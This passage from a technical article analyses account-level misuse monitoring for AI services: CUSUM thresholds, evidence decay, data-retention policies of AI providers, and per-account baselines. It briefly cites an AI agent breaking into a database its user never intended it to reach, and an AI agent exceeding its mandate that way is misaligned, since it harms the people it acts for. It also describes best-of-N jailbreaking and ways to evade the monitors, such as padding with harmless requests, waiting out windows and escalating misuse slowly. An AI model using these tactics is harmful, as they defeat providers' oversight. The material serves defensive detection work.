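With the threshold h at 13.8, the bound on the probability of a false alarm is 0.05% for an account with 500 requests and 5% for one with 50,000. Past a million requests, the bound is above 100%, so it no longer limits the probability. Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, point out that with any constant threshold, the probability of a false alarm approaches 1 as the history grows, because the average time to a false alarm is finite. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) gives thresholds that control this probability over a limited number of observations, and uses average run length when the number is unlimited.

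If the illustrative model is exactly right, the actual risk is much smaller. The average run length at this threshold is about 75 million requests, so the probability of a false alarm within 50,000 requests is about 0.07%. The risk still grows almost in proportion to use, so a customer with 100 times the traffic has about 100 times the risk per account-year, as long as both risks are small.

### Thresholds that rise with use

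To give light and heavy accounts the same risk, the provider can raise h with the logarithm of the number of requests. If ε is the largest acceptable false alarm probability over an account's history, then

h = ln(n / ε)

With ε at 0.1% per account lifetime, an account that will send 1,000 requests needs a threshold of 13.8 nats, and one that will send 100,000 needs 18.4. At the illustrative evidence rate of 0.0267 nats per request, the extra 4.6 nats raise the detection delay from about 517 requests to 689, so a hundredfold increase in use lengthens the delay by a third.

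The provider may not know in advance how much a customer will use the service. Huang and Veeravalli solve this with a threshold that rises as the requests arrive. At request n it is

h(n) = ln(ζ(r) × n^r / ε)

Here r is any number above 1, and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2^r + 1/3^r + …, which is fixed once the provider chooses r. The formula gives each possible starting point a share of the allowed risk. The shares shrink fast enough for later starting points that their total never exceeds ε, even over an endless history.

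With r at 1.1 and ε still at 0.1%, the threshold is 16.9 nats at the 1,000th request and 21.9 at the 100,000th. The latter is 3.5 nats higher than if the provider had known the final number of requests, which delays detection by about 131 more requests. Huang and Veeravalli also prove that any test that limits both the probability of a false alarm over the whole history and the probability of a late detection must allow a delay that grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the history's length.

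A rising threshold gives a slight advantage to an attacker with an old or busy account. If the provider sets h to ln(n / ε), someone who steals the key to an account with a million requests can make about 258 more requests before detection than someone using an account with 1,000. That difference may matter if the attacker needs only a few hundred requests.

Whether the provider should equalize each account's false-alarm risk depends on how misuse arises. Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, studied attacks on physical systems such as water networks. They choose the threshold that minimizes the cost of investigating false alarms plus the damage an attack does before detection. Suppose false alarms per request fall in proportion to e^(−h), where h is the threshold, and damage rises steadily with delay.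 If each account faces one attack regardless of its number of requests, n, the best threshold also rises with ln n. If attacks become more frequent in proportion to use, the best threshold is the same for every account. Theft of an account's key may be closer to the first case, since a thief needs to steal it only once.

### When innocent behavior changes

The guarantees depend on the first step of the proof, in which an innocent account's likelihood ratio stays at 1 on average. If many customers adopt a new programming tool whose error messages look suspicious, the amber rate for innocent accounts might rise from 2% to 3%. The average ratio would then grow by 2% with every request instead of staying at 1, because each request would multiply it by 0.03 × 3 + 0.97 × 0.959 = 1.02.

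The provider might not notice right away, because a typical innocent account's total still falls. But the rare upward runs become much more common. With h at 13.8, the lifetime false alarm probability of the test without resets rises from at most one in a million to about one in 140. CUSUM's average run length drops from about 75 million requests to about 50,000. An account with 50,000 requests would have about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, up from 0.07%.

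The same can happen if only some customers' work has a 3% amber rate. The average over all accounts might still be close to 2%, but the guarantee would fail for those customers.

### When amber marks come in bursts

Dependence between requests can inflate an innocent account's score just as much, even if the overall amber rate is exactly right. Suppose, as in the earlier betting example, that 2% of an innocent account's requests are marked amber in the long run, but half of the requests right after an amber one are amber too. A request that follows an amber one then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.959, or about 1.98, on average, instead of 1.

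In this illustration, CUSUM's average run length at h = 13.8 falls from 75 million requests to fewer than 20,000, far below the roughly one million (e^h) that the threshold is supposed to guarantee. To restore that protection, the provider would have to raise h to about 48 nats. The detection delay would then grow from 517 requests to about 1,800, assuming that misuse still supplied 0.0267 nats per request. This increase of about 1,300 requests is much larger than the 172 added to cover a hundredfold longer history.

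If each request is scored based on the account's earlier requests, an innocent account's risk score no longer tends to rise as its history grows. This scoring depends on how often one amber mark follows another in innocent accounts, which can be measured from ordinary traffic alone.

### A guarantee that failed within days

*Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* measured how far a calibrated test can drift from its guarantee. Ships broadcast their identity by radio, but the system doesn't verify it, so the researchers tried to recognize each ship's transmitter from small imperfections in its signal. They recorded ships in the Istanbul Strait over 13 days in September 2026, trained a neural network on the transmitters of 35 ships, and tested it on traffic from at least ten days later. The detector calculated how unusual each radio burst looked compared with known transmitters and fed the result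 to the rank-based CUSUM that Kurt and colleagues had developed.

When the researchers split the original recordings at random for calibration and testing, the theory predicted that a genuine burst would lower the total by an average of 1.354, and they measured 1.352. Ten days later, genuine bursts lowered it by only 0.74.

The totals of genuine ships still tended to fall, but false alarms were far more frequent than the theory allowed:

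| Threshold | Guaranteed bursts per false alarm, at least | Measured bursts per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4 | 21,000 | About 108 |
| 38.7 | More than 100 trillion | About 433 |

In the second row, a threshold more than three times as high made false alarms only four times rarer, when it should have made them billions of times rarer. The researchers attribute this to changes in the signals over time. Dependence between successive bursts probably contributed too, since some ships' signals may have looked unusual for long stretches. If successive bursts were independent and the total fell by 0.74 on average, a much higher threshold should still have helped far more.

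The detector could still tell genuine and unknown ships apart. Its AUC was 0.956 after ten days, and the researchers found no consistent loss when they compared the same networks on the original and later recordings. But the scale of the scores had shifted. A threshold that gave false alarms in 5% of 50-burst trials during the original session gave them in 20.9% ten days later. A provider that monitored only its classifier's AUC could miss such a change.

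To fix this, the researchers reset the threshold using the first quarter of the later traffic from known ships, which took 4.7 hours to arrive. The false alarm rate on the remaining traffic dropped to 5.3% per 50-burst trial, and the detector still caught 88.8% of the trials from unknown ships. The method needs no examples of attacks, but it assumes that the traffic used for the reset is genuine. An attacker who transmitted during those hours under a known ship's identity would raise the threshold.

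The same method would be harder to use for AI accounts. A 5% false alarm rate over 50 observations is much too high for customers who send thousands of requests. The researchers say they had too little data to measure very low rates. A provider has far more traffic for checking its threshold, but it can't be sure that all of it is innocent.

### Growth rates compared

The figures below are for innocent accounts in the illustrative example, except those for the repeated significance test, which come from normally distributed data. They hold if requests are independent and the amber rate for innocent accounts stays at 2%.

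| Rule | Probability of a false alarm as the history grows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at a fixed count | Near zero, then quickly near 100% | 20 amber marks: 0.3% at 500 requests, 53% at 1,000 |
| Independent checks | 1 − (1 − a)^n | 0.3% a month: 16.5% over five years |
| Repeated significance test | Rises slowly to 100% | 5% level: 37% after 100 tests, 53% after 1,000 |
| Likelihood-ratio test without resets | Never above e^(−h) | h = 13.8: at most one in a million |
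| CUSUM with a fixed threshold | At most n × e^(−h), but eventually 100% | h = 13.8: at most 5% at 50,000 requests |
| CUSUM with h rising as ln n | Stays below a chosen limit | 172 more requests of delay for 100 times the use |

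## Decay, time windows and data retention

A plain running total gives an amber mark from two years ago the same weight as one from this morning. That makes sense only if the same person has been doing the same kind of work throughout and the classifier hasn't changed. If a security tester moves to web design, the old amber marks are poor evidence about the new work. A company may give a departing employee's key to a successor, or someone may steal the key. Providers also replace their classifiers, and a new classifier may not mark the same requests amber.

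A provider that changes classifiers can partly correct for the change without considering how old the scores are. If it calibrated each classifier separately, it can add the old and new scores, because both are in nats. Otherwise it has to run the new classifier over the old requests, which it can do only if it still has them.

One reason to let evidence fade is that the people behind an account can change. Suppose a misusing account has a one-in-1,000 chance of permanently returning to innocent use after each request. If the provider knew for certain that the account was misusing the service 693 requests ago, the probability that it still is would be 0.999^693, or about 50%. The half-life of the evidence should therefore roughly match how long misuse tends to last, which a provider would have to estimate from past cases.

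This argument is only about whether an account is misusing the service *now*. If someone ran an attack in March and then stopped, the provider may still want to close the account in June. For that it needs a record of what happened in March, which a decayed score doesn't provide.

### Windows, decay and resets

A hard window counts only the most recent requests, for example the last 500. In the illustrative example, an innocent account has about 10 amber marks in such a window, and a misusing account with an attack fraction of 20% has about 30. The rule is easy to explain to customers and auditors. But each mark counts in full until it leaves the window and then not at all, so an attacker who learns the window's length knows exactly how long to wait. The provider also has to store all 500 results, because it needs to know which one drops out next.

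Exponential decay is smoother. With each request, the provider multiplies the old score S by a number λ slightly below 1, then adds the new request's contribution z:

S = λS + z

A mark that is k requests old counts for λ^k of its original value, so its half-life is ln 2 / (−ln λ) requests. The provider stores only S.

CUSUM, which never lets the total fall below zero, removes old evidence in a third way. Only later requests can lower the total W, so if it is 10 when a customer stops sending requests for a year, it is still 10 when the customer returns.

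| Rule | What the provider stores | How old evidence leaves the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard window | Every result in the window | All at once, at a fixed age | An attacker can wait it out |
| Exponential decay | One number | Gradually | Slow misuse may never build up a high score |
| CUSUM | One number | Later ordinary requests cancel it | Nothing fades while the account is idle |

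### The arithmetic of decay

In the simplest version, z is 1 for an amber mark and 0 for any other request. The score settles where the loss from decay balances the gain from new marks. If a share p of requests is amber and requests are independent,

mean = p / (1 − λ)

standard deviation = √[p(1 − p) / (1 − λ²)]

For the illustrative accounts, with one standard deviation after the ± sign, this gives:

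| λ | Half-life | Innocent account | Misusing account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 requests | 2 ± 1.0 | 6 ± 1.7 |
| 0.999 | 693 requests | 20 ± 3.1 | 60 ± 5.3 |

Memory can be measured as 1 / (1 − λ), which is 100 requests for λ = 0.99 and 1,000 for λ = 0.999. Ten times the memory makes the gap between the two means ten times larger but increases chance variation only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The gap therefore grows from 4.0 to 12.8 of the innocent account's standard deviations. In general, separation grows with the square root of memory. A hard window would need to cover about 2,000 requests to separate the accounts as well as λ = 0.999 does.

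Even with a gap of 4.0 standard deviations, an innocent account at λ = 0.99 is above 6 roughly once in 1,000 requests, and the misusing account is above 6 only about half the time. If scores followed a normal distribution, the innocent account would be above 6 only about once in 30,000 requests, but amber marks are rare and each one adds a full point, so the distribution has a long upper tail. At λ = 0.999 the provider could set the limit at 40. An innocent account would be above it for fewer than one request in a million, and an account that had been misusing the service for a while would almost always be above it.

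However, the longer memory makes the average score react more slowly. When an innocent account turns to misuse, its score covers half the remaining distance to the new level in each half-life. At λ = 0.999, it takes 693 requests to rise from 20 to 40. The illustrative account that made 10,000 innocent requests and then 500 at an attack fraction of 20% would have an average score of 36, which is below the limit but five standard deviations above the innocent average. Its plain sum of log-likelihood ratios was −175 nats, which did not indicate misuse.

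A provider can also apply decay to log-likelihood ratios. At λ = 0.999, the innocent account then settles at about −19 nats instead of falling indefinitely, and the misusing account settles at about +27. At λ = 0.99, the two levels are −1.9 and +2.7, so the misusing account would rarely get near a threshold of 13.8. An account's average score can't exceed its average evidence per request times the memory. The misusing account therefore needs a memory of at least 517 requests, or a half-life of at least 358, for its average to reach 13.8 nats.

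Part of the earlier guarantee against false alarms still holds with decay. Without decay, the average of e^S across innocent accounts stays at 1. Multiplying S by λ raises e^S to the power λ, which by Jensen's inequality can't push the average above 1. So the probability that an innocent account's score is at or above h at any given request is still at most e^(−h). The probability that it reaches h at some point in n requests is at most n × e^(−h), the same bound as for CUSUM. The e^(−h) cap over an account's whole lifetime no longer holds, because decay shrinks the negative score that innocent requests build up, giving the score new chances to reach the threshold.

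### Decay by requests or by days

Measuring half-lives in requests, as above, lets busy and quiet innocent accounts settle at the same score, but it also lets an attacker speed up the decay by sending harmless requests as padding. At λ = 0.99, a program that sends 690 of them overnight divides the old score by about 1,000, leaving only the score of about 2 that any innocent account has.

With time-based decay, S might halve every 30 days, regardless of how many requests arrive. The provider stores the time of the last update next to the score and uses λ = 2^(−t/30), where t is the number of days since that update. Padding no longer removes old marks, but an account that sits idle before changing hands has a lower score when the new owner takes over.

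But the score now depends on how much traffic an account has. An innocent account with 10 requests a day settles at about 9 amber marks, and one with 500 a day settles at about 433. Any fixed limit that suits the first account will flag the second. Log-likelihood ratios solve this problem, but innocent traffic again builds up a negative total that delays detection. The busy innocent account settles at about −408 nats. If a thief took over all its traffic at an attack fraction of 20%, the total would take about 23 days to get back to zero.

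A sensible compromise is to use CUSUM's floor and decay together:

W = max(0, λW + z)

The floor stops a busy account from building up a large negative total. Time-based decay removes old suspicion from a quiet account, but it also removes evidence against a slow attacker. At 10 requests a day and a half-life of 30 days, the illustrative misusing account's score levels off at around 12 nats.

### Several half-lives at once

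No single half-life suits every campaign. The next table compares three invented patterns of misuse, which are a burst of 100 requests that all belong to the attack and steady misuse at attack fractions of 20% and 5%. Each figure is the score's average distance from the innocent mean, in the innocent account's standard deviations. The scores count amber marks. Figures for the burst are from just after it ends, and those for steady misuse are from after the score has settled.

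| Half-life | Burst of 100 | Steady 20% | Steady 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 requests | 12.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 693 requests | 6.1 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 6,931 requests | 2.0 | 40.4 | 10.1 |

The shortest half-life is best for the burst and nearly useless for misuse at 5%. The reverse is true of the longest, which also responds so slowly that, at 10 requests a day, the score of an account that turned to misuse would need almost two years to get halfway to its new level.

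A provider can run all three scores side by side by storing three numbers per account, but this gives an innocent account more ways to set off an alarm. If the provider uses log-likelihood ratios and divides its allowance for false alarms equally among the three scores, each threshold rises by ln 3, or 1.1 nats, which delays detection by about 41 requests. That delay seems small given that the scores together cover both an attack that takes an afternoon and one that takes months.

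### Deletion as a hard window

A provider that deletes its records after 30 days can base later calculations on at most 30 days of requests. At 10 requests a day, the illustrative misusing account makes 300 requests in that time and supplies about 8 nats of evidence. If one account in 100,000 misuses the service, 8 nats raise the probability of misuse to about 3%. Reaching even odds takes 11.5 nats, or 43 days at that pace, though any particular 30-day window has about a one-in-five chance of containing enough amber marks to reach them. An attacker who sends at least 15 requests a day supplies the 11.5 nats within 30 days on average.

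But a provider can maintain a running score without keeping any requests, by scoring each one as it arrives, updating the total and discarding the text. Without decay, sixty days of these updates would give 16 nats from the same account. The length of the window then depends on how long the provider keeps the score, and scores can have their own retention rules. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the prevention of harm requires it. According to its documentation, these logs can contain classifier outputs as well as prompts and responses. Approved customers can have their content excluded, but this may not exclude the scores. As of November 2025, Anthropic kept the text of chats flagged as violations for up to two years and their safety classification scores for up to seven.

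A risk score is hard to check after the requests behind it have been deleted. If all that remains is a total of 14 nats, a reviewer can't tell whether it came from misuse split across many requests or from a developer whose legitimate work looked suspicious for a week. A customer who disputes the result can't point to the requests that caused it, and the provider can't rescore them with a better classifier.

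Keeping the text of requests also matters when the evidence exists only in a combination of them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, who leads product policy at OpenAI. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A sum of scores wouldn't reveal the connection, so a monitor needs the earlier text or at least notes on it. Keeping a buffer of an account's most suspicious requests also requires storing their text.

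### Anthropic's 30-day rule

In 2026, how long to keep prompts and answers became a commercial dispute. Many businesses had bought access to AI models under *zero data retention*, which means the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing a request. Anthropic ended this for its most capable models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company requires 30 days of retention for "Mythos-class" models, which include Claude Fable 5 and its successors, on every platform that offers them. The change didn't affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

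Anthropic cites best-of-N jailbreaking and larger campaigns, such as state espionage or data extortion, as reasons for the 30-day period. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker tries hundreds of near-identical wordings of the same prompt, hoping that the model will comply with at least one. These may all arrive within an hour, so a day of data would probably be enough to catch them. A campaign that lasts for months is a much better argument for 30 days, and perhaps for more.

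Anthropic doesn't claim to have calculated the retention period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the company argued only for storing data for a "meaningful period of time". In the illustrative example, no single period could suit every attacker, since 30 days is ample for one who sends 100 requests a day but too short for one who sends five.

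Under the rule, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags content, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and each access goes into a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Customers objected anyway, mostly because of their obligations to other people. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a business takes on another "trusted data vendor", it has to notify its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Many regulated firms also have to control who sees privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own reviewers have clearance and training that an outside company's reviewers lack. The Next Web's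 *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. InfoQ (2026) pointed to teams that had chosen Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, specifically because it kept their data in place. Under Anthropic's current rules, data from Bedrock customers stays within Amazon's cloud.

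In a risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the decision would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. The company wrote that the decision was nevertheless essential for stopping attacks that span many requests.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI did not adopt Anthropic's rule. On August 19, 2026, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across requests while preserving zero retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts the rule's premise that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, but the two companies disagree about who has to hold the text.

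In the zero-retention version, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which OpenAI stores the content, encrypted with keys only the customer has. In both versions, automated systems review related interactions together. If they find a problem, OpenAI receives the type of activity and its severity, but not the text, and uses this information to decide whether to act. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the underlying requests, for example to appeal.

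"Zero retention" means that OpenAI keeps nothing and the customer keeps the data needed for monitoring. In CBINEWS's Chinese-language report *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says more generally that a system can't detect behavior over time unless it retains some information over time. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible, since security products have long worked with derived signals, but thinks it will be hard to verify. The work of investigating has also moved to the customer.

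OpenAI's promise also has exceptions. The company can, with written notice, make particular models ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. It can then store those customers' content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, where people may not review it unless the law requires that. Under another arrangement, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Part of the difference from Anthropic's original rule is therefore that Anthropic required retention from everyone who used the covered models, while OpenAI can require it customer by customer.

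For some of this traffic, OpenAI may keep flagged content and only a sample of the other requests for automated review. That would be enough for a simple account score if the company also counted the requests it didn't keep. In the illustrative example, every request that isn't amber adds the same −0.042 nats to the score, so the provider only needs to know their number.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

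Anthropic changed course within two weeks. On September 1, 2026, it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers and the main cloud companies. Eligible customers got zero retention on the newest models until the system was ready. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes this as backing away after pushback from enterprises. Anthropic maintained its argument for storing data, however. The 30-day rule still applies to organizations that have zero-retention arrangements but haven't received notice of eligibility, and the new system also requires storage, but in the customer's own cloud account.

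A public beta opened on November 23. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. Automated systems analyze conversations in the customer's storage and look for patterns across requests, including AI agents exceeding their users' intentions. When they find one, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team retrieves the case and investigates. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't read the content. The cloud company runs the safeguards itself on Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Claude.

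The three arrangements differ mainly in who holds the text and who gets the alert:

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who holds the keys | The customer, if eligible and if it chooses to | The customer, if it chooses this option | The customer, when OpenAI stores the text |
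| What automated review reads | Prompts and answers from the past 30 days | A rolling window of traffic | Content across related interactions |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
| Can the provider's staff read flagged text? | Yes, approved reviewers | No, with fully automated review | No, unless the customer shares it |

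Both newer designs resolve the objection about outside reviewers, but the provider can't read the requests behind an alert, so it can't confirm for itself that the alert was correct. OpenAI has to make enforcement decisions from a label, a severity level and whatever the customer chooses to share.

Sending the alert to the customer works well if the culprit is a thief with a stolen key, a rogue employee or a misbehaving agent, since the customer wants to stop all of them, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker. Anthropic's eligible customers include large banks and other established companies. Among these, stolen credentials are probably a more realistic threat than a malicious customer, and Anthropic says it has seen such thefts. If the customer is a front company set up to buy access, it is safer for the provider to get a signal too.

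The window can also be shorter when customers store the data themselves. The Stack reports that customers will store the monitored data under their own retention policies. If a customer deleted all of it after a week and the system set no minimum retention period, the illustrative account with 10 requests a day would supply only about 1.9 nats of evidence before the data was deleted. Keeping a running score separately would avoid this, if the customer's contract allowed it.

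Data retention terms are still changing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that eligible Bedrock customers have zero data retention through December 31, 2026. After that, Amazon will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated review. It won't share the data with the companies that make the models, and it plans to let customers use their own keys and storage.

### What the announcements leave out

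Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's preview explains how its system turns many requests into one alert. Neither gives a threshold, a half-life or a false alarm rate per request or per account, or mentions whether the system keeps a running score. A language model that rereads stored conversations would fit both descriptions. As Help Net Security points out, Anthropic also didn't disclose the length of its rolling window, which determines how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to evade detection. An obvious reason to keep the length secret is that publishing it would help attackers. OpenAI's documentation refers customers to a technical white paper and a separate guide for Private Safety Processing.

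The false alarm rate matters most to the customers who now have to staff the alert queue. Suppose a bank has 5,000 employees who each send 50 requests a day, and a provider runs the illustrative CUSUM on each employee's requests with a threshold of 13.8. If requests are independent and the amber rates are exactly right, the bank gets about one false alarm every 300 days. If half of the requests that follow an amber one are also amber, as in the earlier example of bursts, it gets more than twelve false alarms a day. A bank can't tell from the public descriptions which of these rates to plan for.

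## What counts as normal for each type of account

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems, so testers spend much of the day on requests that look like attacks. Suppose the illustrative classifier marks 6% of a tester's ordinary requests amber. The misusing account with an attack fraction of 20% has the same rate, so a test with a baseline of 2% amber can't tell the two apart. Both scores pass a threshold of 13.8 after about 517 requests, or about ten working days at 50 requests a day.

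To correct the baseline, the provider has to work out what misuse would look like in a tester's account. If a fifth of the account's requests belong to an attack, 22% of those are marked amber, along with 6% of the rest, for an overall rate of 9.2%. Each amber mark then adds ln(9.2/6), or 0.43 nats, to the account's score, and any other request subtracts 0.035 nats.

| Average change per 1,000 requests (illustrative) | Innocent tester | Tester who misuses the service |
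|---|---|---|
| With the 2% baseline | +27 nats | +63 nats |
| With a 6% baseline | −7 nats | +8 nats |

The innocent tester's score now falls, but the evidence rate drops from 0.0267 to 0.0079 nats per request. As a result, a tester who turns to misuse can make about 1,750 requests before triggering the alarm, compared with 517 for an ordinary customer.

Even that may be optimistic, because it assumes that a tester's attack requests look worse than the same tester's authorized ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) treats penetration testing and network scanning as harmful only when the purpose is malicious, and the purpose may not be clear from the requests.

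Leaving the baseline uncorrected would be worse. If one account in 100 belongs to a tester and one in 100,000 to a misuser, and both have the same amber rate, the provider flags 1,000 testers for every misuser. More requests don't fix this. Even after 1,000 requests, when the score of +27 nats looks like near certainty, the real probability of misuse is still about 0.1%.

### How account types differ

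Providers don't seem to have published amber rates by account type, so the differences below follow from how each kind of customer is likely to work.

| Account | Volume | Mixture | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual subscriber | Low and irregular | One person, many topics, few amber marks | One unusual project can dominate a month |
| Software developer | Medium to high | Mostly code, with some debugging that resembles an attack | Long runs of requests about one bug |
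| Security professional | Medium to high | Many amber marks all year | Bursts that last as long as a client's project |
| Student on security exercises | Low, and ends with the course | Practice attacks among ordinary homework | Many students do the same exercise in the same week |
| Company key shared by employees | High | Many people's work in one stream | Weak from one request to the next, strong when a whole team handles one incident |
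| Reseller or application | Very high | Strangers' requests, or one narrow product | Every request may contain the same template |
| Autonomous agent | Very high, in bursts | One assignment divided into many steps | Retries that are almost copies |

An accurate yearly average isn't enough for a security professional. Suppose the tester's 6% amber rate is the average of client projects at 12%, which make up 40% of the requests, and office work at 2%. During a project, even the corrected score rises by 0.021 nats per request and passes 13.8 after about 660 requests. The provider needs to calibrate on whole projects or allow for the bursts in some other way.

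A shared key has the opposite problem, because the other employees' requests dilute the evidence. If 100 people use a key equally and one of them misuses it at an attack fraction of 20%, the key's amber rate rises from 2% to 2.04%. A test tuned exactly to that increase would need about 3.4 million requests to reach 13.8 nats, 34,000 of them from the misuser. If the company sends a separate identifier for each employee, the provider can score the misuser separately and needs only 517 of their requests.

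Some familiar signs of misuse are useless for accounts that run agents. Several requests per second may have helped to expose the 2025 espionage campaign, but that speed is normal for an agent. A high score may also reflect the agent's behavior rather than the customer's intent. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent that exploits a vulnerability to get into an internal database its user never meant it to enter.

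A published false alarm rate also depends on which benign traffic was used to measure it. Alfano and colleagues set their monitor to flag at most 5% of "challenging" benign traces, each the record of one agent's work. An ordinary developer would probably get far fewer flags, while a security professional who runs 20 such agents a day might get one false flag every day.

### The population, the peer group and the account's own past

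A baseline for the whole population is the easiest to estimate because there is plenty of data. One attacker can also hardly influence it. If 1% of all accounts misused the service and had an amber rate of 6%, the average rate would rise only from 2% to 2.04%. But this baseline is wrong for anyone whose work is unusual.

Comparing an account with a peer group works better, as long as the provider can decide which accounts belong in the group. Grouping accounts by their requests is circular, because an attacker's suspicious requests would put the account among security testers, where those requests look normal. It's safer to group accounts by facts that an attacker can't easily choose, such as a verified employer or the type of product a company has built.

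The account's own past is the best-fitting baseline, and it is particularly useful for detecting theft. Suppose a customer who edits documents has an amber rate of 0.5%, and a thief starts using the account at an attack fraction of 20%, which raises the rate to 4.8%. A test with the customer's own baseline reaches 13.8 nats after about 210 requests, while one with the population's 2% baseline takes about 1,060. A personal baseline can also include the customer's usual working hours, programming languages and systems. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that stolen business credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior.

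### A baseline for a new account

A new account has no past, so the provider has to start from the group's rate and move toward the account's own as requests arrive. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage* is a standard way to do this. The baseline is a weighted average:

baseline = (n × own rate + m × group rate) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of requests the account has made, and m is the number of requests that the group's rate is worth. The method is "empirical" because the provider estimates m from how much accounts in the group differ. If the group's average rate is μ and the true rates of its members have variance v, then under the usual model (a beta distribution of rates)

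m = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1

Suppose developers' true amber rates average 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.63 percentage points. Then m is about 500. Observed rates vary more than true rates because of chance. Among accounts with 1,000 requests each, the observed standard deviation would be 0.77 points, so the provider has to subtract the variance due to chance before calculating m.

The table shows the baseline for a new account in this group if 6% of its requests come up amber from the first day.

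| Requests so far | Amber marks | Weight of own history | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 6 | 17% | 2.7% |
| 500 | 30 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 2,000 | 120 | 80% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 600 | 95% | 5.8% |

In a more varied group, the account's own history gains weight sooner. If testers average 6% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, m is only about 140. When requests come in related bunches, n should be the effective number of independent requests, so the estimate moves away from the group's rate more slowly.

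### When misuse becomes the baseline

The baseline is becoming more accurate if the owner of the account in the table writes network tools for a living, but if the owner has been misusing the service since the first day, the changing baseline is making the provider's test less likely to flag the misuse.

A test with a fixed baseline of 2% would catch this misuser. If the provider instead updates the baseline after every request, as in the table, and keeps testing for an attack fraction of 20% on top of it, the score rises more and more slowly. It peaks at about 5 nats on average after roughly 750 requests, when the baseline has reached 4.4%. The score then tends to fall, so a typical account of this kind never triggers an alarm.

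Misuse that grows slowly has the same effect even in an account with an honest past. Suppose the baseline is a decaying average with a memory of 5,000 requests, and the attacker raises the attack fraction by one percentage point every 1,000 requests. The amber rate climbs from 2% to 6% over 20,000 requests, but the baseline trails it by at most about one point. A test for an extra 20% of attack requests treats a gap that small as ordinary variation, so the score tends to fall throughout.

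A provider can limit this contamination by learning only from requests that are several months old, or by capping how far an account's baseline may rise above its group's. Both slow the correction for honest customers with unusual work. A more thorough remedy is to run two scores. One compares the account with a fixed group baseline to catch misuse present from the start, and the other compares it with its own past to catch sudden changes. As with using several half-lives, splitting the false alarm allowance between the scores delays detection only slightly, here by about 26 requests. The provider still has to assign each account to the right group, or every penetration tester will trigger the group score.

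### What insider-threat detection has measured

Employers face a similar problem when they look for staff who abuse their access or for stolen staff accounts. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google has used for this since 2018. One neural network converts facts about the employee, such as role, team, projects and meetings, into a list of numbers. Another does the same for a document or database, based on who has opened it before. The further apart the two lists are, the more unusual the access.

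Google had too few real incidents to train on, so the researchers trained the system on ordinary activity and artificial mismatches between people and resources. They then tested it on simulated attacks hidden in Google's real traffic, where it identified attackers with a false alarm rate below 0.01% per user per day. For single events, such as opening one sensitive document without a reason, the rate was as low as 0.0003% per event. The researchers acknowledge that keeping false alarms this low means missing more attacks.

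With over 100,000 employees, Google would get about ten false alarms a day at a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per user-day, which matches the ten daily reviews the researchers planned for. At the same rate, an AI provider with ten million daily users would get 1,000 a day.

Results from other studies are probably less reliable. Many use the CERT Insider Threat Test Dataset, in which innocent behavior is generated by random sampling. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that real employees are far less predictable, so false alarm rates measured on this dataset are likely too low. Even these rates are often around 1%. A provider that tested its account scores on synthetic customers would have the same problem.

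Facade's use of peers should partly transfer to AI accounts. Facade ignores an unusual event if several people with similar coworkers did something similar at about the same time, since there is usually a business reason. The same rule would suit a class of students who all attack the same practice server. But the rule depends on it being much harder to compromise several people than one, and someone who can open 20 AI accounts could make them look like a class.

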